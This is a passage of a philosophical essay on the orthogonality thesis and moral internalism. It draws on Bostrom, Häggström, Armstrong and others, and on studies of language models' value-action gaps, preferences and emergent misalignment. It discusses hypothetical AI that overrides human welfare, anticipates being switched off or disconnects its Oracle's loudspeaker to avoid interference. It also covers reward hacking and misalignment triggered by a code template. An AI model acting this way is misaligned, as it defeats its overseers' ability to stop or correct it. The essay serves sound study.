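3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the moral truth acts in accordance with it.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent agent would act morally.

Dung calls the combination of the three premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but some of the views it involves are fairly popular. He notes that 65 per cent of metaethicists in the PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral facts to discover. Support for internalism was 41 per cent, so if the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

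Line 3 is much stronger than ordinary internalism, which requires only some motivation. Suppose that a paperclip weighs one gram and the machine could turn the whole Earth into about 6 × 10²⁷ of them. It would spare the planet for the sake of the roughly eight billion people on it only if it valued each life at more than about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ paperclips. A machine that valued each life at a billion paperclips would have some moral motivation in every choice that affected people, but it would still kill everyone.

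A weak motivation could matter if sparing people meant giving up few paperclips. Someone who weighs 50 kilograms contains enough matter for 50,000 paperclips at most, so the same machine would leave her alone if that meant giving up only the paperclips it could make from her body, and not those it could make from the planet she lives on.

This machine has two final goals, since it cares a lot about paperclips and a little about people. Ordinary internalism therefore rules out a machine that sincerely judges killing to be wrong and cares only about paperclips, but it allows one that behaves in almost exactly the same way.

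The argument also depends on the claim that moral judgements must motivate an agent in every domain. If they had to motivate it only in some domains, the machine's judgements might influence how it advised people about their own lives but not how it ran its factories.

Even if the argument succeeded, moral behaviour might not be good for us. Häggström mentions the possibility, from Bostrom's later book, that if morality requires maximising pleasure, a perfectly moral superintelligence might replace human beings with matter arranged to feel more pleasure than our brains can.

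### When a belief motivates by itself

Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate would block the argument at line 3. Bostrom welcomes this support but doesn't want to depend on it, so he gives three reasons why the orthogonality thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves.

A superintelligent machine's moral beliefs could motivate it and still be defeated by a stronger desire. It might believe that killing is wrong, and be moved by that belief, but want paperclips more. Danaher (2012), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, doubts this. He expects moral beliefs, if they motivate at all, to motivate very strongly, because a moral belief gives a person a decisive reason to act. But a decisive reason isn't the same as a decisive motive. Michael Smith could think he has a decisive reason to give to famine relief and still keep his money when a collector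 comes to his door.

A commenter in *Superintelligence 9*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, objects instead that we can measure a motive's strength only against other motives. The commenter concludes that Bostrom is saying moral beliefs might motivate weakly, which makes Hume nearly right. That seems true, but it doesn't undermine the reply, because most internalists already accept that other desires can defeat moral motivation.

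Bostrom also suggests that great intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs. In 2012 Danaher objected that an agent can't be good at reaching its goals without being good at forming accurate beliefs. In 2014 he was more sympathetic, and compared Bostrom's suggestion with Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection favours behaviour that helps an animal survive, whether or not the beliefs behind it are true. Many philosophers reject Plantinga's argument, and developers would presumably try to give a machine true beliefs. But Bostrom only needs to claim that high intelligence doesn't guarantee true beliefs in the domains we care about, and Danaher thinks this is harder to refute. A paperclip maximiser needs accurate beliefs about steel and about anyone who might switch it off, but it's less obvious why it would need accurate beliefs about whether it ought to make paperclips.

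In the same discussion, Bostrom remarks that an agent could be superintelligent "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain". The restricted claim also allows a gap in one area, but of a different kind. Instrumental rationality is skill at getting what one wants, so a machine with a gap in it would plan badly about some subject, whereas the meat-eater plans her dinners well and just isn't moved by one of her judgements. A gap in instrumental rationality could also make the machine less dangerous, since people would find it easier to stop a machine that couldn't reason well about them.

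Finally, Bostrom says that a superintelligence might be so alien that it had nothing like beliefs or desires. Danaher thinks this does little more than restate the thesis, because Bostrom simply assumes that someone could build such a system to pursue any goal. A mind without beliefs or desires might also make no moral judgements, and then internalism wouldn't apply to it. But the machine in question answers questions about ethics and uses information to plan, and it's hard to see what that information could be other than something like belief.

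Danaher is inclined to think that some moral beliefs motivate by themselves. But he admits there are decent objections to both internalism and moral realism, and concludes that we should proceed "as if" the orthogonality thesis were true. This is a sensible precaution, but it isn't evidence for the thesis.

### Whether an unmoved machine is judging at all

Dung accepts internalism for the sake of argument. This is the view that nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without being motivated to do it. He argues that this wouldn't protect anyone, because internalism only limits what we can call a moral judgement. A professor of moral philosophy could still know every theory, give excellent advice and feel no inclination to follow it.

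Similarly, a machine could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism implies only that the machine hasn't genuinely judged killing to be wrong, which, as Dung says, "is not comforting".

He replies that Häggström's argument faces a problem whichever way we understand knowing the moral truth. If knowing it includes being moved by it, a machine might give all the right answers and still lack moral knowledge, so we can't assume that intelligence would bring that knowledge. If knowing it doesn't include being moved, the machine could know the moral truth and not care.

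An internalist could respond by claiming that moral belief, in a sense that doesn't already include motivation, always *causes* motivation. Giving the right answers sincerely would then be enough to change what the machine wanted. Dung says that internalism isn't a hypothesis about causes, which is true of Tresan's version, the one he compares to the definition of a planet, but not of the direct account, on which the judgement produces the motivation. On Smith's theory, for instance, a machine that tended towards coherence would come to want to spare people if it believed that its fully rational self would want to.

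Even so, Smith's theory is not enough to support the argument, because it covers only practically rational agents, and Dung notes that a superintelligence might not meet a condition like that. It could be superb at planning and have no tendency to bring its desires into line with its beliefs about what it would want if it were fully rational. Those beliefs might also be false, since a fully rational paperclip maximiser might still want only paperclips. Suikkanen's evolutionary argument for a direct mechanism has little bearing on a machine that engineers have trained.

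Dung may go too far in saying that the reason amoralists fail to make genuine moral judgements is independent of their intelligence. He cites Bromwich, who argues that amoralists may not understand moral terms, and a superintelligence seems likely to be good at understanding them. Dung's reply still works if the understanding amoralists lack just consists in being moved. But if it is something more, such as a full grasp of what suffering is like, someone could argue that greater intelligence would supply it and that motivation would follow. That causal claim would need its own evidence.

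Dung says that to refute the orthogonality thesis, a critic would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He finds some evidence against this in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to get the highest score it can from a formula its designers choose. When they choose badly, the system often becomes very good at the wrong thing. In a video game, for example, it may go round in circles collecting points and never play the game as intended. The method works with many different formulas, so a system's skill and its goal seem to vary independently. Dung admits that this might not hold for the wide range of real-world abilities a superintelligence would need, or for systems that learn in other ways.

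### Reflecting on a goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear the paperclip maximiser use "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that could escape human control would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a goal that the agent never questions. Someone whose parents had raised her to maximise paperclips could ask whether this was worth doing, and it would be odd if a superintelligence couldn't.

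They list four ways in which a defender of the thesis might respond. The table gives Häggström's verdict on each.

| Possible response | Häggström's verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent can't reflect on its goals | Contradicts the definition of superintelligence |
| It can reflect on them but doesn't | An open question that may depend on its design |
| It reflects on them but never revises them | Nearly right, with a few special exceptions |
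| It revises them but doesn't act on the new ones | Contradicts what a goal is |

Müller and Cannon think all four conflict with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. But this shows only that some intelligent agents do so, and there could still be others that don't.

Häggström's main response is that the agent would reflect on its goal without revising it. Suppose something prompts the paperclip maximiser to consider preserving ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by the only standard it has at that point, which is how many paperclips each would produce. Keeping its present goal will nearly always win. It would give up that goal, for example, if a more powerful machine promised it 10¹⁷ paperclips for doing so and threatened to destroy every paperclip it found otherwise, because changing goals would then lead to more paperclips.

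The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its goal and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that its goal would then have been to maximise paperclips only until it found something worthier, not simply to maximise them. He later admitted that the answer was somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a final goal that moral knowledge won't change. He seems right about the circularity. If a miser reads a book about poverty and starts giving his money away, we don't usually conclude that his goal had always been to pursue money only until he found something better.

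Müller and Cannon also complain that defenders of the thesis draw an arbitrary line between the thoughts a machine can have and the ones it can't. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Defenders expect it to conclude that it should kill all humans to improve its chances of winning, but never that "Killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal".

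Häggström replies that the machine could consider both thoughts but would accept only true ones, just as greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. For an agent that cares only about Go, he says, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the second thought is false. This dismisses the thought too quickly, because the machine could presumably understand what Müller and Cannon mean by the phrase. His better answer is that if they mean killing everyone would leave less pleasure in the world, after subtracting the suffering, the machine can agree that this is true and still care only about Go.

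Häggström briefly dismisses the possibility that an agent might revise its goals without acting on the new ones, because he takes an AI's goal to be whatever it acts to achieve. If revising a goal means acquiring a new one, he is right about the extreme case. A machine that never did anything for any ecosystem, whatever its opportunities, wouldn't have the goal of preserving ecosystems in any useful sense. This reasoning resembles the argument that values are patterns in conduct, and both allow exceptions. A machine might pursue its new goal when it writes plans and its old one when it runs a factory, or the new goal might be real but usually outweighed.

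"Revising its goals" could also mean concluding that it ought to have different ones. Then there is no contradiction, because the machine has changed its judgement without changing its goal. Müller and Cannon discuss an AI that sees that its goals aren't the ones it should pursue but has no motivation to act otherwise. This is the case that matters for Häggström's argument, and a definition of "goal" can't rule it out. They object that it is unclear whether a superintelligence without motivation is possible, or whether it would be dangerous. But here they have moved from a machine without *moral* motivation to one without any motivation, and the paperclip maximiser is motivated to make paperclips.

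Häggström doesn't claim to have settled the matter. Following a suggestion from Armstrong, he pictures a machine's final goal as moving through the space of possible goals while the machine reflects. The goal could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but in only one place if the Tall Order is true. There might also be a limited number of places where it could settle, in which case designers would have to start the machine near a good one. In an earlier paper, *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), he considered moral realism and three other challenges to that framework and called them "far from conclusive".

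### Predicting people

*The domain of orthogonality*, a post on an online forum, offers a more practical reason why a machine would learn morality, which is that it would need to. The argument has three premises:

1. There are moral truths, and anyone who fully comprehends them is moved to act on them.
2. People's behaviour depends so much on these truths that nobody could predict it accurately without knowing them.
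3. A machine whose goal affects people must be able to predict them in order to succeed.

A machine that planned to turn people into paperclips would have to predict how they would try to stop it. By the time it knew enough to outwit them, it would have learned morality and changed its plans. The author jokingly warns that this argument is motivated reasoning, and lists some exceptions. A machine needn't predict people if its work is too subtle for them to notice, if they would notice only when it was too late, or if it is so powerful that nothing they do matters. The last exception is a large one, because the original worry was about an extremely powerful machine.

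The weak step in the argument is the move from modelling people's morality to judging by it. To predict that Californians will vote to ban cages for hens, a machine needs to know that many of them think cages are wrong, but it doesn't have to think so itself. A confidence trickster can rely on an honest man to repay a loan without feeling any duty to repay one himself. Hare's inverted commas were meant to mark beliefs about what other people call wrong, and internalists don't say that such beliefs must motivate anyone. The post seems to acknowledge the difficulty, and raises the question of whether merely implicit knowledge of moral truths would be enough.

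Sometimes the best way to predict a judgement is to make it yourself. You can predict a good mathematician's answer to a long sum by doing the sum. If people were as good at finding moral truths as mathematicians are at sums, a machine might predict their next moral reform by working out what is right, and it would then hold a moral belief of its own. But people's moral opinions also depend on their upbringing and interests, so a machine would often mispredict them unless it modelled their mistakes too. Even if the machine did form a moral belief, this wouldn't show that the belief would stop it from acting immorally.

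### Learning a goal

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, brings ethics in earlier, while the machine is still working out its goal. "Maximise paperclips" is a surprisingly vague goal. It leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips so flimsy they would snap in use, and whether something is still a paperclip if everyone who might have used it is dead. Petersen thinks programmers couldn't answer all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn its final goal.

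It isn't obvious how an agent could learn what final goals to have. A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips can learn that mining is a good idea by checking whether it leads to more paperclips. But if the machine changes its final goal to meet some further standard, that standard looks like its real final goal, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. Yet people seem to learn what to want. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer more than money, we think he has improved. Petersen suggests the standard is coherence, or how well an agent's beliefs and possible goals fit together. He thinks this is definite enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal itself.

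Coherence by itself may not make anyone good. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. His own argument therefore adds several steps:

- A coherent agent must cooperate with its future selves, unlike the version of Parfit's Tuesday man who plots against himself.
- For software that can copy or split itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, so the machine must treat both alike.
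- Looking backwards, it will see its designers as predecessors whose goals it has inherited, and will conclude that they wanted paperclips that people could use.
- A designer may be a mad scientist, but there is no sharp line between her goals and those of other people either.

The machine ends up looking for the goal that fits best with everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks this search is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

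This argument doesn't depend on internalism, because the machine is supposed to learn what its own goal is, not make a judgement that then moves it. However, the step back from the machine to its designers is hard to accept. People know that sexual desire evolved because it led to offspring, and they can use contraception without being incoherent. Similarly, the machine could understand exactly why its designers wanted paperclips without sharing their reasons. Even if the lines between agents are blurred, it could give more weight to goals close to its own, much as people favour their families.

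Petersen accepts that his argument may fail for a goal simple enough to specify exactly, such as making as many objects as possible of one alloy, shape and size. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He could give that estimate without thinking any one step of his argument unlikely. His summary of the argument has six steps, and if they were independent and each had an 82 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 30 per cent.

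### Building values in

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that an AI must meet several conditions to have its own ethics and not just rules imposed by its designers. One is moral intentionality, which means intending to do what is right based on principles the AI has worked out for itself. Lu says that this doesn't presuppose internalism. An intention is a commitment to a plan, and someone can intend to keep a promise while feeling little desire to. By this standard, a paperclip maximiser whose opinions about ethics are all correct still has no ethics of its own, but this affects only how we describe the maximiser, as with Dung's unmoved machine.

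Lu also suggests that a superintelligence could combine its ethical reasoning and its intentions in a single utility function that governs every decision, so that no other aim could override its moral ones. The machine's design would then make the unrestricted claim true of it, but the same design would work just as well with the goal of making paperclips in place of ethics.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks existing systems already combine intelligence with values. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting human writing, which mixes facts and values. If asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is…", a model will almost certainly choose something like "morally wrong". Heylighen says that if a model is asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, there is zero probability that it will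 propose using human flesh. He makes a possible exception for models trained on commentaries on Bostrom's paperclip example, though most models have presumably been trained on these.

Heylighen also argues that a machine with a single goal couldn't work in the real world, because it would have too many possibilities to consider. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves. He thinks an intelligent agent needs many different values to identify which possibilities are relevant, so a machine with only one goal would never become a threat.

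Chess doesn't support Heylighen's argument well. AlphaZero, which Müller and Cannon mention, plays far better than any person with no goal except winning. It has learned which positions tend to lead to a win, so it doesn't need to examine every sequence of moves. A machine could similarly learn which steps tend to lead to paperclips. Heylighen's argument is stronger outside games, where nobody can list the possible moves. Even there, a machine could learn from people which facts are relevant to a task and use that knowledge for a purpose they would hate.

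The evidence from language models also doesn't distinguish between modelling morality and judging by it. A model that predicts human writing well must be able to continue a murderer's speech in a thriller as well as a sermon, so its good answers about killing don't show what would guide it if it were pursuing a goal. Dung notes that companies also train these models with reinforcement learning, and Heylighen himself describes how systems that learn this way exploit loopholes in their scoring. If Heylighen is right about language models, one way of building an intelligent machine tends to give it human values. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is only the claim that an intelligent machine without those values is possible.

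## Artificial agents whose judgements guide only some of what they do

An engineer who wanted a machine with good moral opinions and no moral motivation could try to build its judgement and its motivation separately. *General Purpose Intelligence* (Armstrong, 2013) describes several machines made by joining separately built parts. Armstrong is defending the orthogonality thesis, so he asks what goals engineers could give a machine and leaves aside whether there are moral truths. Informally, he says that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. For example, if a machine ends up making ice cream whatever happens to it, making ice cream is one of its goals.

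Armstrong doesn't describe his machines as making value judgements. But if we suppose that they do, they become useful test cases for the restricted claim, because we can stipulate exactly which parts of the machine a judgement influences.

### A chess computer and a threatened reasoner

Armstrong repeats an online commentator's question about how good at chess a computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. The obvious answer is that no amount of skill at chess would make it do so. He thinks the wording makes a big difference to people's intuitions. Many people find it plausible that all rational beings would come to share a morality, but hardly anyone would expect all very efficient algorithms to end up performing the same task.

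An internalist could reply that these descriptions aren't equivalent, since a rational being may have to make moral judgements and an efficient algorithm needn't. The chess computer rates positions by how likely they are to lead to a win, but it makes no moral judgements, so it has none about hunger that could fail to influence what it does. It shows that skill needn't bring moral concern, but it isn't a counterexample to the unrestricted claim.

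Armstrong also describes a machine that could have moral opinions. Someone with a gun to her head will do almost anything the gunman wants, and she'll use all her intelligence to do it well. Armstrong suggests combining both roles in one machine. One part is a capable reasoner whose overriding goal is to survive. The other is a simple monitor that checks whether the machine is making progress towards some goal, and punishes or erases the reasoner if it isn't. In a milder version, the monitor rewards the reasoner, much as a company pays an employee to write emotional press releases that she doesn't agree with.

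Suppose the goal is to make paperclips, and the reasoner judges that it would be wrong to melt down a hospital's beds for the metal. The monitor will erase the reasoner if it makes fewer than 1,000 paperclips a day. If scrap metal would also yield 1,000, a reasoner with any moral motivation will use the scrap, but if the scrap would yield only 999, it will take the beds. This is consistent with the unrestricted claim, because the reasoner's judgement still motivates it but is outweighed by a stronger motive to avoid erasure.

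Armstrong expects that a reasoner anything like a person would soon adopt the goal as its own, as some hostages come to side with their captors, and the monitor would then be unnecessary. He doesn't discuss what would happen to the reasoner's moral opinions. It might stop thinking that it was wrong to take the hospital beds, in which case its judgement and motivation would have changed together. Or it might still think so but no longer mind, which would make it an amoralist on that question.

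### A question-answerer attached to a planner

Armstrong uses the name "Oracle" for a superintelligent machine that accurately answers people's questions about the world. If someone could build an Oracle, they could connect it to a much less intelligent planner with any goal they liked. The planner would ask the Oracle what each available action would lead to and choose the one that best served its goal. Together, the two would be a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is possible only with certain goals must therefore deny that anyone could build an Oracle.

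Armstrong's Oracle answers questions about matters such as the likely results of a policy. Suppose it also answers questions about ethics, at least as thoughtfully as any person, and is part of a system with a planner. The planner picks whichever plan yields the most paperclips and never consults the Oracle about ethics. It can make 900 paperclips from scrap or 1,000 from a hospital's beds, so it takes the beds. If a visitor asks the system whether this is wrong, it answers yes and gives excellent reasons.

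We can apply the interventionist test by changing only the Oracle's verdict. The system will then tell the next visitor that taking the beds is fine, but its plan won't change. Even if the scrap and the beds each yielded 1,000 paperclips, it would be no more likely to take the beds than before. We can never show that a real person's judgement has a weight of exactly zero, but we know it here because we stipulated how the system works.

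We must also assume that nobody who hears the verdict can interfere. If the hospital's staff would unplug a machine that told them it was about to do something wrong, the planner would predict this and might settle for the scrap or disconnect the Oracle's loudspeaker. Changing the verdict would then change the plan. But this isn't the kind of influence internalists mean, because the planner would react the same way to a noisy fan that might attract the staff.

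### Whose judgement it is

If the judgement belongs to the whole system, the system thinks it is wrong to take the beds but takes them without any reluctance, so the unrestricted claim is false. There is a good reason to attribute the judgement to the whole system. It seems natural to say that the system believes the hospital has 300 beds, because the planner gets its facts from the Oracle, and the verdict comes from the Oracle too. Someone who credits the system with the belief but not the judgement has to explain the difference. Non-cognitivists can do this, since the planner uses the number of beds as people use their beliefs, but nothing in the system uses the verdict as people use their desires.

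Perhaps only the Oracle makes value judgements, and the system as a whole doesn't. The system is then like a company whose managers never read the ethics adviser's memos, so nobody both thinks the plan is wrong and carries it out. This description is attractive, but the Oracle might be able to refuse when the planner asks how many paperclips the beds would yield. If it judges that it ought to refuse but answers without reluctance, the same puzzle arises for a smaller agent, the Oracle itself. If it can't refuse, the puzzle goes away, but then it's doubtful that the Oracle is an agent at all.

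Or perhaps the system makes no judgements at all. The Oracle might only predict what thoughtful people would say about the beds, in which case it uses "wrong" in Hare's inverted-commas sense. As with Patrick, we could test this by checking whether it ever defends a moral conclusion that everyone around it rejects.

The accounts of moral motivation give different verdicts:

| Account | Does anything in the system judge that taking the beds is wrong? |
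|---|---|
| Constitutive | No, because nothing in it has any inclination to leave the beds alone |
| Direct | Only if its failure to be moved comes from some general fault, such as incoherence |
| Assisted | It can, and what it lacks is a further state, such as a desire to avoid doing wrong |
| Conditional internalism | It can, if the system is irrational or fails some other condition |

To make the verdict effective in this system, we have to add a connection; taking something away won't do it. Someone who holds the direct account might say that the verdict tends to motivate the system but that something blocks the tendency, as packing protects a fragile glass. The comparison doesn't fit well, because we can make the glass breakable just by removing the packing.

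Conditional internalists have to say what is irrational about the system. The planner is consistent and good at getting what it wants. On Smith's theory, the system may be incoherent because it thinks a fully rational version of itself would want to leave the beds alone, but it doesn't want to. But if only the Oracle has that thought and only the planner has wants, each part may be coherent on its own. Whether the system is irrational then depends on whether it is one agent, which is what we were trying to find out.

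The assisted account explains this case most easily. An engineer could make the planner subtract 200 paperclips from the score of any plan that the Oracle labels wrong. The beds would then score 800 and the scrap 900, so the system would use the scrap. The Oracle's verdicts would not change, and the penalty would act like a desire to avoid doing wrong.

The engineer could also make the subtraction apply to plans about hospitals but not farms. The system would then call it wrong to harm patients and wrong to harm cattle, in the same sense and for equally good reasons, but only the verdict about patients would affect what it did. This system would closely resemble the meat-eater. So if the Oracle's verdicts are judgements, someone could build an agent whose judgements guide it in one domain and not in another. An internalist who accepts the restricted claim could agree that this system makes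 judgements while denying that the original system did, since no moral verdict ever affected the original system's plans.

### Learning that you should make helium

In these examples, a machine fails to care about something that people care about, but we can also imagine a case where we don't care. Suppose philosophers prove that people should, above all, increase the amount of helium in the universe. You follow the proof and can't find a flaw in it, but you still don't care about helium. "Should" here covers all your reasons, moral or not, so you can't say that you have better reasons to do something else.

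Some moral realists think you could understand everything about what you should do and still not care, just as you can know the height of a mountain without wanting to climb it. Other realists think anyone who fully understood why helium mattered would want to make it, so if you don't, you must be missing something. But it's hard to see how understanding a fact could change what people want regardless of what they wanted before. On a third view, what you should do depends on what you would care about if you understood everything. If you still wouldn't care about helium, then it isn't true that you should make it. A drawback of this view is that a perfectly informed paperclip maximiser may be doing exactly what it should.

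You might start making helium anyway, out of a general desire to do whatever you should, or you might decide that your motivation is faulty and try to repair it. In both cases your judgement motivates you, even though helium itself never appeals to you. The case is a counterexample to internalism only if you do neither and feel no inclination to do either.

It would also be strange if your other judgements still moved you as usual. Suppose you think you should keep a promise to a friend, and this moves you. If it moves you simply because it is a judgement about what you should do, the judgement about helium should move you too. But perhaps it moves you because you care about your friend, and nothing you care about depends on helium. Externalists can readily give this second explanation, which would allow the judgement about the promise to move you even though the one about helium doesn't.

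The case is weak evidence by itself, though, because it is hard to imagine how a proof could show that helium matters more than anything else without also making helium seem at least somewhat worth having.

### Agents that can revise what they value

Campolo's *Free agents* (2023) describes a design in which a machine's reasoning about value can change what it pursues. The machine learns a map of the world whose points are possible states and whose arrows are actions leading from one state to another. A function f gives every state a number, and the machine tends to move towards states with higher numbers. The designer chooses the initial f, but the machine also learns "mental actions", such as copying information into a workspace and comparing it with something in memory. Sequences of these actions amount to reasoning, which can change f. Campolo compares this to a philosopher who revises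 her beliefs about ethics and then behaves differently.

*Free agents* also describes a simpler robot. Its programmers give it rules for acting and separate rules for storing opinions about value. If it ever sees yellow, for example, it stores the opinion that yellow is the most important colour. At first these opinions don't affect what it does. But the robot has a monitor that compares its actions with its opinions. When the monitor detects a mismatch, it saves an action that fits the opinion better, makes the robot take that action the next time the same situation arises, and then rewrites the original rule. The monitor misses many mismatches, but eventually the robot picks yellow shoes over red ones.

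Because the monitor corrects one situation at a time, the robot might choose yellow shoes and still choose red hats. The same opinion would then guide some of its choices and not others. The assisted account can easily describe this, since it holds that the robot had the opinion all along and that the monitor is a specific disposition to bring its actions into line with it. The constitutive account has more trouble, because it implies that the stored sentence about yellow wasn't a judgement before the monitor started work, but it's unclear whether the sentence became one when the robot changed its shoes or only after it had changed its hats as well. An internalist could say that this is a matter of degree, but would then have to accept that a judgement can guide an agent in some areas before others.

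An obvious objection to free agents is that a machine might form moral opinions but have no incentive to change f. Campolo suggests defining beliefs about value as beliefs that make the machine change f to match, and admits that this may look silly because it assumes the incentive that the machine might lack. The definition would settle what to call the machine's opinions, but not whether they would influence the machine.

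Campolo also suggests that beliefs about value come with a further belief that acting in line with them is more reasonable than acting against them. If so, a machine to which engineers added something like the robot's monitor would have no incentive to remove it, unless the monitor conflicted strongly with the machine's initial values. This is a large exception, since a machine that initially valued only paperclips would have a strong incentive to remove a monitor that kept making it spare hospital beds.

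### Stated values and chosen actions

Language models are the closest existing systems to these machines, since the same system can give opinions about values and make choices. Lu thinks current models don't meet the conditions for having an ethics of their own, because they only predict the next word of a moral sentence or adjust to rewards. But Lu also says these conditions concern what a system can do, not how it does it. By that standard, working by predicting words doesn't show that a model can't reason about morality.

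Experiments can show whether a trained system's dispositions in one domain carry over to others, but they can't easily settle whether models make judgements or whether judgements have to motivate. If a model's stated values don't match its choices, an internalist can deny that the statements were judgements, and if they do match, an externalist can say that training happened to connect the two.

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared seven language models' stated agreement with values with the actions they picked. The study tested 56 values in each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics, such as work and religion. In one task, a model rated its agreement with a value such as loyalty. In the other, it chose between two descriptions of what someone might do, one expressing the value and one going against it.

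The two tasks gave conflicting results in 14 to 19 per cent of the 7,392 cases. Shen and colleagues also report an F1 score, which, as they calculated it, measures only how well the two tasks' results match on which values a model *rejects*. The scores range from 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini, which makes the models look much less consistent than the rate of conflicting results does. However, the models rejected values in only about 20 to 30 per cent of their responses, so random answers would score only about 0.3.

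The models also erred in different directions, so the mismatches weren't all failures to act on a professed value. In nearly all of GPT-3.5-turbo's mismatches, it rejected a value and then picked the action that expressed it. In about four fifths of Claude Sonnet 4's, it endorsed a value and then didn't pick the action that expressed it.

Some of the mismatches may not be real conflicts. In one, a model rejected "social power" at work but then picked a description of someone who makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines, as most managers do. In another, a model endorsed loyalty but picked the option of publicly criticising members of one's religious group, perhaps because honesty outweighed loyalty there. Choosing between two descriptions is also closer to answering a question than to acting, so the study mostly compares what models say in one format with what they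 say in another.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, used more realistic dilemmas and tested people too. They turned 3,000 requests for advice posted on Reddit into 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions that expressed different values. Ten models and 47 people answered questions from this set and filled in a standard questionnaire about ten basic values. The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

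With only ten values to compare, the difference between those figures means little, so the models seem to be about as inconsistent as people. Part of the human inconsistency is probably noise, because people gave the same answer only 69 per cent of the time when a scenario came up again. The models' choices were much steadier. The values expressed in any two models' choices had a correlation of at least 0.99, even though different companies had made the models. Something stable evidently guides what they choose, but the questionnaire doesn't measure it well.

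### Favourite topics, costs and rewards

A better way to measure motivation is to see what an agent will sacrifice. In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) proposed an early test of this kind for artificial agents. An agent that values helping for its own sake should keep helping as the sacrifice grows, but should quit more readily on tasks unrelated to morality. They tested only the helping part, using simulated agents that could fetch fruit for a partner, so they drew no conclusion about the agents' motives.

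Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tested how three of Anthropic's Claude models responded to costs and rewards. They first asked each model hundreds of times what it would like to talk about. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often named consciousness. Each model could then move around a simulated building with four rooms of letters to read and answer. One room had letters about the model's favourite topics, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

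Each model had ten sessions in each of three conditions. The first condition had no coins. In the second, entering the room with the favourite topics cost 20 coins and entering the room with the criticism cost 2. In the third, the model earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for entering the critical one. The table gives the average number of letters each model read in the favourite room, then in the critical room.

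| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Critical room pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | no clear favourite | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

Opus 4's choices matched its stated interests in all three conditions, but only narrowly when the critical room paid most. The two Sonnet models switched to the critical room when it paid more. The coins they earned had no stated use, so it isn't clear why earning them should outweigh another preference, though that is what seems to have happened. The models also made mistakes. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty, and Sonnet 4 often got stuck repeating itself. In one session Opus 4 described its own pursuit of coins as "hypocritical" and then spent most of its time in the hallway.

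These results are at best indirect evidence about value judgements, because liking a topic is different from judging something right or wrong. They also don't show that a model's stated interests influence where it goes, since training might have produced both the statements and the movements. To rule this out, researchers would have to change a model's stated interest and see whether it then went to a different room. Tagliabue and Dung don't claim to have shown that the models have preferences in any demanding sense.

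### Narrow training that spreads

Other experiments do change the model. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models such as GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers containing security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. Afterwards the models also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. They praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

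*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar spread from training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, with subtly wrong advice doing slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice. But as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, Betley and colleagues found no such effect from training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. This suggests training on bad answers gave the models a worse character in general, not just one bad habit. If dispositions always spread like this, we wouldn't expect trained systems to behave like the meat-eater.

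In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment doesn't always spread widely through a model's behaviour. They trained models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Then they asked eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, both normally and with an instruction to put the answer in a template that looked like Python code. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

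| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Normal questions | Same questions with the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1 | 43.3 |

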